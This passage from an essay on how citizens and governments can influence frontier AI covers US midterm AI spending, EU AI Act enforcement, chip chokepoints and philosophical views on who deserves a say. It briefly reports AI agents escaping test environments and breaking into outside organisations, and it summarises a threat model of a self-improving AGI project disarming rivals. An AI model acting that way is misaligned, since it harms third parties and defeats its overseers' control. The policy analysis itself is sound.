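Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development. In a Pew survey published the same year, 58% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. Three states have acted in line with those views, but Congress has not.

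One reason may be that few people base their vote on the issue. Newton reports that voters in the November 2026 exit polls complained about prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. A legislator can safely ignore an opinion held by 80% of her constituents if none of them will vote against her over it.

### AI and its money in the 2026 midterms

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats took control of both houses of Congress. They gained at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Opposition to data centres helped shape key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat a senator he had called "the face of data centers".

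It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to any of these victories, since an unpopular president and high prices would probably have hurt Republicans anyway. Local ballot measures are better evidence because voters were deciding only on data centres. They voted against the data centres in 40 of 41 measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Citizens also decided these results directly, without relying on a legislator. But they can block only the local building, and a firm can build in another county or country and train the same model there.

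AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats, and most of it came from two networks with opposing goals. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic, which has barred an associated non-profit from using its donations for elections.

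Both networks spent most heavily on a June primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using campaign records, puts their combined spending at $21.3 million. Bores lost, even though Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained less than the result suggests.

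One purpose of such spending may be to frighten other legislators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs trying to punish lawmakers who push for state AI rules. If a state senator in Ohio drops a bill because of what happened to Bores, the spending has worked, even though no election result will show it.

By autumn the networks had become more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina, who lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

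Some accounts of the election make the AI industry's defeat look larger than it was by combining it with the cryptocurrency industry's. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that about $170 million of the $250 million spent by the two industries' super PACs was crypto money. The most expensive loss, $64 million in Ohio, was the crypto industry's. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), she reports that the two industries spent $74.7 million backing losers and $28.3 million backing winners in the twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars during the election cycle and, Newton writes, got almost nothing in return.

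These losses are good evidence that a large donor cannot simply buy a seat, at least when voters are angry. They are weaker evidence that voters control the firms, because the new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027. It can then investigate companies, withhold money from the administration and block nominees, but a new law will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. Newton cites a prediction by the journalist Shakeel Hashim that a bill on frontier models will pass early in 2027 and that Trump might sign it. If so, November's voters will have completed the second of the five steps.

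### Citizenship without a competitive vote

China's constitution describes its citizens as masters of the state, but they vote directly only for deputies to local congresses. Those deputies choose the deputies at the next level, and so on up to the National People's Congress, and the Communist Party controls who can rise. In March 2023 the congress gave Xi Jinping a third term as president by 2,952 votes to none.

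A Chinese programmer in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, can vote for the local congress. If she had a Korean passport instead, but the same home, job and friends, she would lose that vote, and DeepSeek would release the same models. She would also no longer be subject to the exit rules for Chinese citizens. Her citizenship therefore increases the state's power over her without giving her any noticeable influence on it.

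Chinese officials still respond to some requests from the public. In a field experiment published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to more than 2,000 county governments. About a third responded, and officials were considerably more responsive when the writer hinted at collective protest or at complaining to their superiors. But the writer's influence came from threatening trouble, which a foreign resident could also do, though at greater risk. Local officials also have little say over DeepSeek.

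American citizenship depends on institutions in the same way. A US citizen who lives in San Juan, Puerto Rico, cannot vote for president, and her one representative in Congress cannot vote on the final passage of a bill. If she moves to Orlando, her citizenship stays the same, but she can vote for president, two senators and a full member of the House.

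## What other governments and their citizens can do

Nearly four in five people live in neither the United States nor China. They cannot vote for the governments that can order OpenAI or DeepSeek to stop, and their own governments have no authority over either firm's headquarters. But a government without a frontier firm may control something the firms want, such as customers, machines, electricity or money. It may also be able to do without the firms if it can run a good enough model itself.

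### Europe's power over its market

A company that sells in the European Union has to follow EU law there, wherever its headquarters are. The EU's AI Act applies this principle to developers of general-purpose models, who must document how they built a model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of such models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

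These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describe what the Commission can do now.

| Power of the Commission | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
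| Demand information, and fine a firm that doesn't answer | Requests since 24 August, no fines |
| Open a formal investigation | None, though two may be close |
| Test a model itself | None |
| Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine a firm up to 3% of its yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more | None |

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv she wanted to know how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

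Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and made formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the firms had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg's sources say formal investigations could open in December or January (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

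So far, the Act has given Europe only answers to questions. It may not be able to give Europe much more in these two cases, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the firms may still have failed in their duty to assess risks. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, the Commission's power begins only when a firm wants to sell a model, after the firm has decided what to build.

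The Commission also has few people to do the work. In spring 2026 only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency was relying at the time on Anthropic's offer of access to its Mythos model. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations.

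A bigger difficulty is that the strongest penalty would hurt Europeans too. Suppose a firm earns €40 billion a year, €8 billion of it in the EU. The largest fine would be €1.2 billion. The firm would make a €500 million change to avoid the fine, but if the change cost €3 billion, it might pay the fine instead. A recall is a stronger threat, since the firm could lose up to €8 billion a year in sales. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. But a recall would leave European companies and hospitals without the model, just as the American order did in June. Like the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic, the threat of a recall is more believable if users can switch to another model.

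Firms can also choose not to offer their models in a market. In 2024 Meta withheld new versions of its Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies, so the European Commission has to consider the risk to exports such as cars and wine when it decides how to regulate OpenAI.

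When a firm does comply, however, the effect may reach well beyond Europe, because a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the Commission will usually sell the same model in the United States. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules through the market the "Brussels effect".

### Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips

Frontier firms train their models mostly on chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC prints the finest circuits on those chips with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In principle, either the Taiwanese or the Dutch government could halt the growth of frontier AI.

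Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how such a position becomes power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks of trade, finance and data tend to grow around a few hubs that everyone else has to use. A state can watch what passes through a hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, it needs legal authority over the hub and institutions capable of using that authority.

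One of their main examples is SWIFT, a messaging service that banks use for international payments. In 2018 it suspended several Iranian banks after the United States restored sanctions that European governments opposed. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, but the United States could threaten the banks that own and use it.

ASML is in a similar position. After American lobbying, the Dutch government did not let it ship its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some older ones too. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, and the US claims authority under its export law over many foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. The Netherlands has never used its chokepoint against an American AI firm.

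Blocking exports of ASML's new machines until American firms accepted European safety tests would hurt TSMC before OpenAI, because ASML sells to chipmakers. The machines already in Taiwan would keep running as long as ASML's engineers serviced them, so it could be many months before AI chips ran short. In the meantime, the US government could block exports of the light sources ASML needs, which would prevent it from finishing machines for any customer.

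Taiwan has even less freedom to act against the United States, because it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. In 2020 the US government barred foreign factories that use American technology from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers. TSMC has since promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, which will gradually move part of the chokepoint to the United States.

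Taiwan did once use its chip exports for its own ends. In September 2025 it announced limits on exports to South Africa, which was pushing Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. It suspended the limits within days, after South Africa asked for talks. South Africa could do little to Taiwan in return, whereas the United States, which protects Taiwan, could do a great deal. Controlling a chokepoint therefore gives a small state real power, but mainly over states that don't protect it.

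### Hosting data centres and supplying money

A country with cheap electricity and empty land can offer a frontier firm a site for a data center. The host government then decides on building permits, power connections and taxes, and could shut the data center down.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest with this. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the first users. It also promised to invest in American data centres. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips to G42, an Emirati AI company. Few countries that are not close American allies could have obtained so many.

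To get the campus, the Emirates had to accept closer ties to Washington. G42 had already removed Huawei's equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and the campus needs American export licences for its chips. If the Emirates cut the power to a data centre to influence OpenAI, OpenAI could move much of the work elsewhere, and the Commerce Department could refuse to license the next shipment of chips. Hosting a data centre lets a government shut it down but gives it no say in what the firm trains there.

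Gulf sovereign funds that own shares in frontier firms have similarly limited influence. They mostly lack control of the firms and can only decline to join the next funding round.

Any of these advantages may also work only once. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based partly on a workshop held days after the June order, calls such leverage "a depreciating asset". A firm that has lost one data centre to a political dispute will build the next one somewhere else. The host therefore has a reason not to carry out its threat, which gives the firm a reason to doubt it.

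### Open-weight models as an alternative

Other governments would need less leverage if they could do without closed American models. A hospital in Lyon that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it regardless of what the US Commerce Department orders.

Open-weight alternatives are close behind the best closed models. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated the lag from Artificial Analysis' scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated a longer lag in computer security, of six to seven months.

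A lag of three months hardly matters for most work. A tax office that summarises letters could use last year's model. The lag matters much more to a bank that must find the security flaws in its software before criminals with a newer model do. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance expects countries to want "good enough" models for most purposes and guaranteed access to the frontier for a few. Unreleased models that the laboratories use internally would make the true gap larger than any of these figures.

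Many developers have already switched. On OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. These figures don't cover all AI use, since they leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, but they do show that people who can choose freely and watch their costs often choose a Chinese model. Singapore's national model and the Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen.

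A downloaded copy protects its users against being cut off, but it gives them no influence over the next model. Moonshot AI could stop publishing weights, or Beijing could make it stop. A government that distrusts Chinese models has to rely on American open-weight models, which lag further behind the frontier. It also needs chips to run any of these models, and its supply depends on Taiwan and US export law.

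### How other countries reacted to the June order

When the order against Anthropic cut off foreign users on 12 June, European politicians treated it as proof of a danger they had warned about for years. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost a model "switched off by a foreign government". Bracy quotes both in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Fried reports that an official French advisory council called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch".

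The European Commission's response was milder. On 14 June, a spokesman said that it was examining the practical consequences for European users, that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty (News.at, *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission announced no countermeasure, and nothing suggests that European complaints helped to end the order.

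The sovereignty policies adopted since June did not necessarily result from the order. To attribute a policy to the order, we would want it to have come afterwards, to address the danger of losing access, and to differ from what the government already had in mind. The best-known candidates each fail at least one of these conditions.

| Policy | Date in 2026 | Why the order probably didn't cause it |
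|---|---|---|
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package | Early June | The Commission proposed it before the order |
| Canada's national AI strategy | Second week of June | The government must have written it before the order |
| EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI | 7 July | Its stated reason is hacking with AI |
| First information requests under the AI Act | 24 August | The Act had fixed the start of enforcement two years earlier |
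| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | 30 November | Its stated reason is human control over AI |

In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen justified the July plan by the speed and low cost with which AI can turn a software flaw into an attack. Mythos Preview had raised that fear in April, two months before anyone lost access. The plan is the easiest to misread as a response to the June order, which had just made Europe's dependence on US models obvious. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) set the plan against that dependence.

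The order may still have won votes or money for plans that already existed. Retailleau's voters may care more about French AI than they did in May, and the EU package may pass more easily. No evidence yet separates the order's effect from that of generally worsening relations with Washington.

Companies reacted faster than governments. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three announcements as responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising and perhaps the release dates, but training such a model takes longer than a few days, so the order gave these developers a sales argument for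 something they had already made.

### Britain's Manchester Compact and other agreements

Britain wants to use diplomacy to get nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for this agreement on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

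The G20 has an advantage over the AI Act in that it includes both of the main home governments, the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either could block the compact or weaken it until it required nothing new. Its declarations also aren't legally binding. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British voters who want binding rules at home may therefore have to wait for governments they didn't elect to agree.

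The EU is trying the same route. Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Brussels has renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, hoping that the November midterms have weakened Trump. If the midterms have made a pact more likely, American voters have helped the EU's plan more than European voters could. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

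### Powerless, or part of a multipolar market?

The pessimistic view is that these options amount to very little. The June order showed how easily a home government can cut off the rest of the world. On this view, every measure other countries could take either needs American permission or would hurt them before it hurt anyone else. Fried comes close to this view of Europe. She thinks it is preparing to use AI everywhere while decisions in Washington, or in a few companies, determine whether it can.

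Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that the market may become multipolar, with more countries able to build competitive AI industries. It points to four trends:

1. High defence spending is creating demand for AI in countries such as Israel, South Korea and Ukraine, and the benefits may spread to civilian companies there.
2. American AI companies are working more closely with their own government and military, which makes foreign customers trust them less.
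3. Governments are willing to pay more, or accept less mature products, to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.
4. Investors may lose patience with the cost of frontier models and turn to cheaper, open ones.

The June order is good evidence for the second and third trends. The fourth looks weaker at the end of 2026, when investors value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars. Chatham House calls its projections speculative.

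The two views conflict less than they seem to. Chatham House distinguishes three races: to build the best AI, to spread it through the economy, and to find uses for it. It expects smaller countries to do better in the last two. Such a multipolar market would let Kenya or Portugal choose between many suppliers, but would not give them any say over what OpenAI trains next. The pessimists are therefore largely right about the frontier, but "powerless" is too strong even there, since two American firms have had to answer the Commission's questions about how they contain their models.

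Countries could gain more by acting together. Some hope that many governments will pool their purchases to support a "third stack", a set of models and hardware that depends on neither the United States nor China. But if ten countries agreed to buy only models that meet a shared safety standard, the United States could offer one of them early access to the next American model in return for leaving. Each country would have a reason to accept such an offer, and would know that the others did too. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance expects the United States to make such separate offers if it sees a third stack as a threat.

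### A French, an Indian and a Kenyan citizen

A French citizen's route to influence is the most indirect but probably the most useful. She votes for a president who sits with the other EU leaders, and for 81 of the 720 members of the European Parliament, which approves the Commission that enforces the AI Act. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect the French developer Mistral. France had influence over the law but no veto, and the rules survived, with the heaviest duties applying only to the most powerful models.

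If she lived in the same flat in Lyon but had a Brazilian passport, the AI Act would protect her equally, but she would lose both votes. With a German passport she would lose only the vote for president, because EU citizens can vote in European elections wherever in the EU they live.

Indian citizens elect a government that can regulate a market of 1.4 billion people on its own. India banned TikTok in 2020, when the app had around 200 million users there, and never let it back. It has been more careful with AI. In March 2024 the government told large platforms to get permission before offering untested AI models, then dropped the requirement two weeks later after companies and investors objected. India could close its market to a frontier firm, but much of the harm would fall on Indian programmers and start-ups. It may get more by bargaining, since the Stanford programme lists India's data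 among the things the United States wants.

Kenya has a small market and controls no chokepoint in the AI supply chain. Microsoft and G42 cited its geothermal energy when they announced plans for a data centre there in 2024, but so far that energy only gives firms a reason to come, without letting the government direct what they do.

Kenyans have had more success in court. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's contractor in Nairobi had paid workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text, which helped make ChatGPT safer. Content moderators who had worked for Meta through the same contractor sued Meta, and in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal confirmed that the case could be heard in Kenya. In 2025 the High Court ordered Worldcoin, an eye-scanning project that Sam Altman co-founded, to delete the data it had collected from Kenyans. These rulings affect how foreign companies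 treat people in Kenya but have little effect on what a frontier firm builds. They also depended little on citizenship, since Daniel Motaung, who brought the first of the moderators' cases, is South African.

Nationality alone can still affect a person's power over frontier AI. Kenya allows dual citizenship, and French citizens abroad can vote in presidential and European elections. If a Kenyan woman in Nairobi also became French and stayed there, she would gain a tiny say in how the EU is governed, and the EU can question OpenAI and fine it. Her Kenyan vote gives her no comparable say.

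## Whether citizenship ought to decide who has a say

Becoming French gives the Kenyan woman a say in EU rules, but it does not change how likely frontier AI is to help or harm her. Her neighbour, who has only a Kenyan passport, faces the same risks without that say. It is hard to see why a passport should decide which of them has one.

A vote can't settle who ought to have a say, because someone must first decide who may vote. Deciding that by a vote would require another electorate, and so on without end. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. Any solution has to rest on an argument about what entitles a person to take part in a decision.

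An invented case helps compare the main arguments. Larch, a Canadian firm, trains a model in a data centre in Iceland, and the Canadian government licenses its release. A year later, a water company in Arequipa, Peru, is using the model to control its pumps when the model shuts them off for a week, and thousands of people fall ill from drinking river water. Who should have had a say in Canada's decision to license the model?

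### Everyone a decision could affect

The most inclusive answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The usual reasons for grouping voters by country are that they share a territory or a history. The political theorist Robert Goodin (2007) argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that people who share these things tend to affect one another, so each has an interest in what the others do. But if those interests justify the vote, people in other countries can have them too. For example, a government's quota on fish binds only its own fishermen but also affects foreign ones.

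If only people the decision actually affects may vote, nobody can tell who they are until the vote is over. If Canada grants the licence, people in Arequipa fall ill, so they should have had votes. If Canada refuses, the model does nothing to them, so they shouldn't have.

Goodin avoids this problem by including everyone the decision could affect, whatever the outcome. People in Arequipa then qualify from the start, but so do people in every other city where a company might use the model. Someone also has to choose which decisions come up for a vote, and that choice could affect anybody. Goodin accepts that his principle ideally means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

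He doesn't think this is feasible. As a second best, he suggests using international law to compensate people affected by other countries' decisions. People in Arequipa would have no vote in Canada but could claim damages. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (Goodin, 2024), he adds a political remedy, a tier of government above the state with authority only over cross-border matters. Everyone affected by those matters would have one vote for its representatives.

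Goodin thinks giving each person one vote is fair only if the new tier of government deals with many different matters, so that people with little at stake in one decision have more at stake in another. A world assembly just for AI would not meet this condition because, like a water board, it would handle a single subject in which some people always have more at stake than others. Goodin sees no easy way to weight votes by stakes, because people would exaggerate theirs.

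David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, objects more basically that having an interest in a decision doesn't generally entitle a person to help make it. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, points out that a job applicant may have a great deal at stake, but she has a right to fair consideration, not to a seat on the selection committee. Similarly, Canadian officials should take the safety of people in Arequipa seriously, but perhaps needn't give them votes.

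A defender of Goodin can reply that the applicant has protection that people in Arequipa lack, because she can complain to the employer or sue if the committee is biased. A Canadian minister who ignores Peruvians loses no votes, and may win some if the licence creates jobs in Canada. A right to fair consideration is worth little if nobody can enforce it. This reply seems correct, but it supports giving Peruvians enforceable claims for damages at least as well as it supports giving them votes. Votes might not help, since Canadians could outvote Peruvians.

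### Everyone a government coerces

A narrower principle is that a government must justify its use of coercion to everyone it coerces. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that this requires letting those people take part, as free and equal persons, in the political process that determines how the government uses its power. Even good, well-explained laws would fail this test if an autocrat imposed them.

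His reason is personal autonomy, because coercion always subjects one person to another's will, even if it leaves her plenty of good options. He applies this to borders, where a state uses guards, detention and deportation against foreigners. He concludes that a state may not control its borders alone unless foreigners have had a part in giving it that right.

In the Larch case, the principle covers foreigners who live in Canada as well as citizens. A Brazilian engineer at Larch could go to prison for breaking the terms of the licence, so she should have a say in Canadian licensing law, although she can't vote there. Icelanders should have a say in Iceland's rules for the data centre. But people in Arequipa have no claim under this principle, because Canada only allowed Larch to release the model and didn't coerce them.

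This is a serious weakness in the case of AI. Canada might owe Peruvians a say if it made tampering with the model a crime for anyone in the world, but it would owe them none when it licensed the model that made them ill. The principle also hardly applies to firms' own decisions. If Canada had no licensing law, Larch could have released the model without any government coercing anyone.

The best reply is that coercion need not be the only thing that entitles people to a say. Abizadeh relies on coercion because he needs nothing broader for his argument about borders, and he doesn't reject the principle that everyone affected should have a say. His principle can therefore serve as a minimum, identifying some people whom a government must include and leaving open whether it should include others.

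Even the minimum may be large because, as Goodin notes, a great many foreigners are subject to the laws of states that now claim the right to prosecute them for acts committed abroad, such as counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism. Miller answers that a law gives a person a claim to take part only if it actually shapes her life.

By Miller's test, the June 2026 order gave Anthropic's foreign engineers in California a claim, since it kept them from their employer's newest models. Foreign customers are a harder case because, although they lost an option, the Commerce Department threatened the company rather than them. Miller and Abizadeh disagree on questions like whether this counts as coercion. Miller argued that even immigration controls are not coercive, and Abizadeh replied in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010).

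### A people that can govern itself

Miller starts with the group instead of the individual. He argues in a 2009 article, *Democracy's Domain*, and again in 2020, that what matters is which groups can govern themselves well. A democracy should be made up of people who can treat one another as political equals and who have enough solidarity to obey laws they voted against. Such a group may make its own decisions. Existing states often qualify because their shared institutions and closely linked interests make political equality easier to achieve.

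A stable membership matters because the losing side in a single vote usually has no influence on the result, but over many votes each member can expect to be on the winning side fairly often. An electorate that changed with every decision, as the principle of affected interests seems to require, would lose this advantage.

On Miller's view, the Canadian people should decide on Larch's licence. He thinks that once a state's borders are fixed, coercion is a better guide than affected interests to who belongs in the electorate. The Brazilian engineer therefore has a good claim to join it if she stays. Peruvians have no claim to a vote on the licence, but they can decide through their own government whether Peruvian waterworks may use such models.

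Abizadeh objects that an appeal to a people's self-determination assumes what it has to prove, namely who the people are. Canada's borders are partly an accident of history, and it is odd to let them determine who has a say over a model that works everywhere. A rich country may also cite its solidarity as a reason to ignore outsiders. Goodin suspects that resistance to a wider franchise often protects privilege, as it did in nineteenth-century Britain, where middle-class people who had just gained the vote were reluctant to extend it.

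Miller accepts that borders are the result of history, but he thinks they are justified where the people inside them can now live together as equals. Where they can't, he thinks we should consider redrawing the borders. If each of two political units would seriously affect the other by deciding an issue, he would also consider merging them or moving the issue to a higher body. The release of a powerful model fits that description well, so his principle could support an international regulator for frontier AI. But he wouldn't necessarily give everyone in the world a vote on its rules, because he thinks rules negotiated by states can be legitimate without direct democratic control.

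The table applies each principle to Canada's decision on the licence.

| Person | Can vote in Canada now | Could the decision affect them? (Goodin) | Does Canada coerce them? (Abizadeh) | Part of a self-governing people? (Miller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian citizen in Toronto | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazilian engineer living in Toronto | No | Yes | Yes | Probably, if she stays |
| Icelander near the data centre | No | Yes | No | No |
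| Peruvian in Arequipa | No | Yes | No | No |
| Canadian citizen who moved to Arequipa decades ago | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Doubtful |

None of the three principles exactly matches the present rule, which is based on citizenship. Miller's comes closest, but even on his view the engineer in Toronto probably has a better claim than the emigrant, though only the emigrant can vote. Only Goodin's principle gives the people who fell ill a claim to a say, and in practice he might accept compensating them instead.

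All three philosophers assume that the decision should be democratic. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) criticises the debate for treating democracy as an ultimate value. If democracy is instead a means to good decisions, it would matter more whether officials listened to Arequipa's water engineers than whether everyone there had a vote.

### Shares that anyone can buy

Giving foreigners votes would require governments to share powers they have shown little wish to share. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests letting foreigners buy some control instead, which would need less agreement. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. The companies would sell shares to people and governments all over the world,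 including rival powers, perhaps with a limit of, say, 20% for any one country.

Shareholders would have a say in running the company, and the host government would keep its regulatory powers. It could block a product, vet technical staff, or halt development until the company met safety standards. Bostrom sees this as a kind of dual veto, because the company and the government would each have significant power.

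Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but the company might reserve the other two classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, which would make citizenship matter again. If Canada had accepted the framework and Kenya hadn't, a Kenyan with 500 Class A shares would have half as many votes as a Canadian with one Class C share. The founders might also keep a majority of the votes, as Anthropic's have, which would leave both the Kenyan and the Canadian without control.

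The main moral objection is that shareholding replaces inequality based on citizenship with inequality based on wealth. At Anthropic's November valuation of $1.3 trillion, a thousandth of the company would cost $1.3 billion. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he asks what the realistic alternative is, and compares his model with a project that the US government owns and Americans control equally.

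Bostrom measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so if they share control equally and nobody else has any, the coefficient is about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at between 0.90 and 0.92, which makes share ownership slightly less unequal than control limited to Americans would be.

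The comparison is useful, but it measures ownership rather than control. Many people own shares through funds, whose managers usually cast the votes. Three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. Bostrom compares fund managers to elected representatives, but representatives answer to voters with one vote each, while a fund manager's richest clients matter most.

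Shareholders also profit from sales, while the harm may fall on people who own no shares. Hardly anyone in Arequipa would have owned shares in Larch, and those who did could not have outvoted investors who wanted the model released. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own. Peru could do that, but it would probably protect Arequipa better by spending the money on testing the software in the city's waterworks.

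The plan also depends on the host government's restraint. Bostrom wants the government to promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Since the government can override shareholders by changing the law, he looks for ways to deter it from breaking the promise. Influential people at home and abroad would own shares, giving them a reason to defend the company, and some of its data centres could be in other countries.

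He also describes a technical safeguard. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular messages to the company's American data centres, which would run only while they received enough messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, but five could not. This might deter the US government from seizing the company, but the government would first have to let foreigners install an off switch in American data centres, and a government willing to do that would be unlikely to seize the company anyway.

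Even if the host kept its promise about property, foreign owners might not be able to use the AI of the firms they invested in. Bostrom accepts that the US government might restrict sales of advanced AI abroad. In June 2026 Singapore's sovereign fund GIC was an investor in Anthropic, but Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let GIC's staff in Singapore use its two newest models. The licence requirement shows that a foreigner can own part of a frontier firm and still depend on the US government for access to its models. It is no evidence that the government would expropriate investors, since GIC kept its shares.

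### A coalition of democracies

Forethought, a research organisation, thinks a company is the wrong place for so much power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues as follows:

1. Whoever governs the first project to build AGI will by default decide whose wishes the AGI follows.
2. If the AGI can improve itself fast enough, the project will soon have systems far more capable than anyone else's.
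3. With those systems, it could disarm other countries and prevent rivals from catching up.

Therefore, the first project might become a world government in practice, whatever its founders intended.

Company law was not designed for choosing a world government. A chief executive might collude with the largest shareholders or ignore them. Even if he obeyed them, a small and wealthy part of humanity would rule the rest. Forethought also expects that the host government would take over a private project as the project's power became clear, hastily and without consulting other countries. Forethought would prefer a coalition of democratic governments to run the project from the start.

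Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, set roughly in proportion to its size. Forethought rejects one vote per country because around 100 small countries would then each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. It also rejects one vote per person because a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

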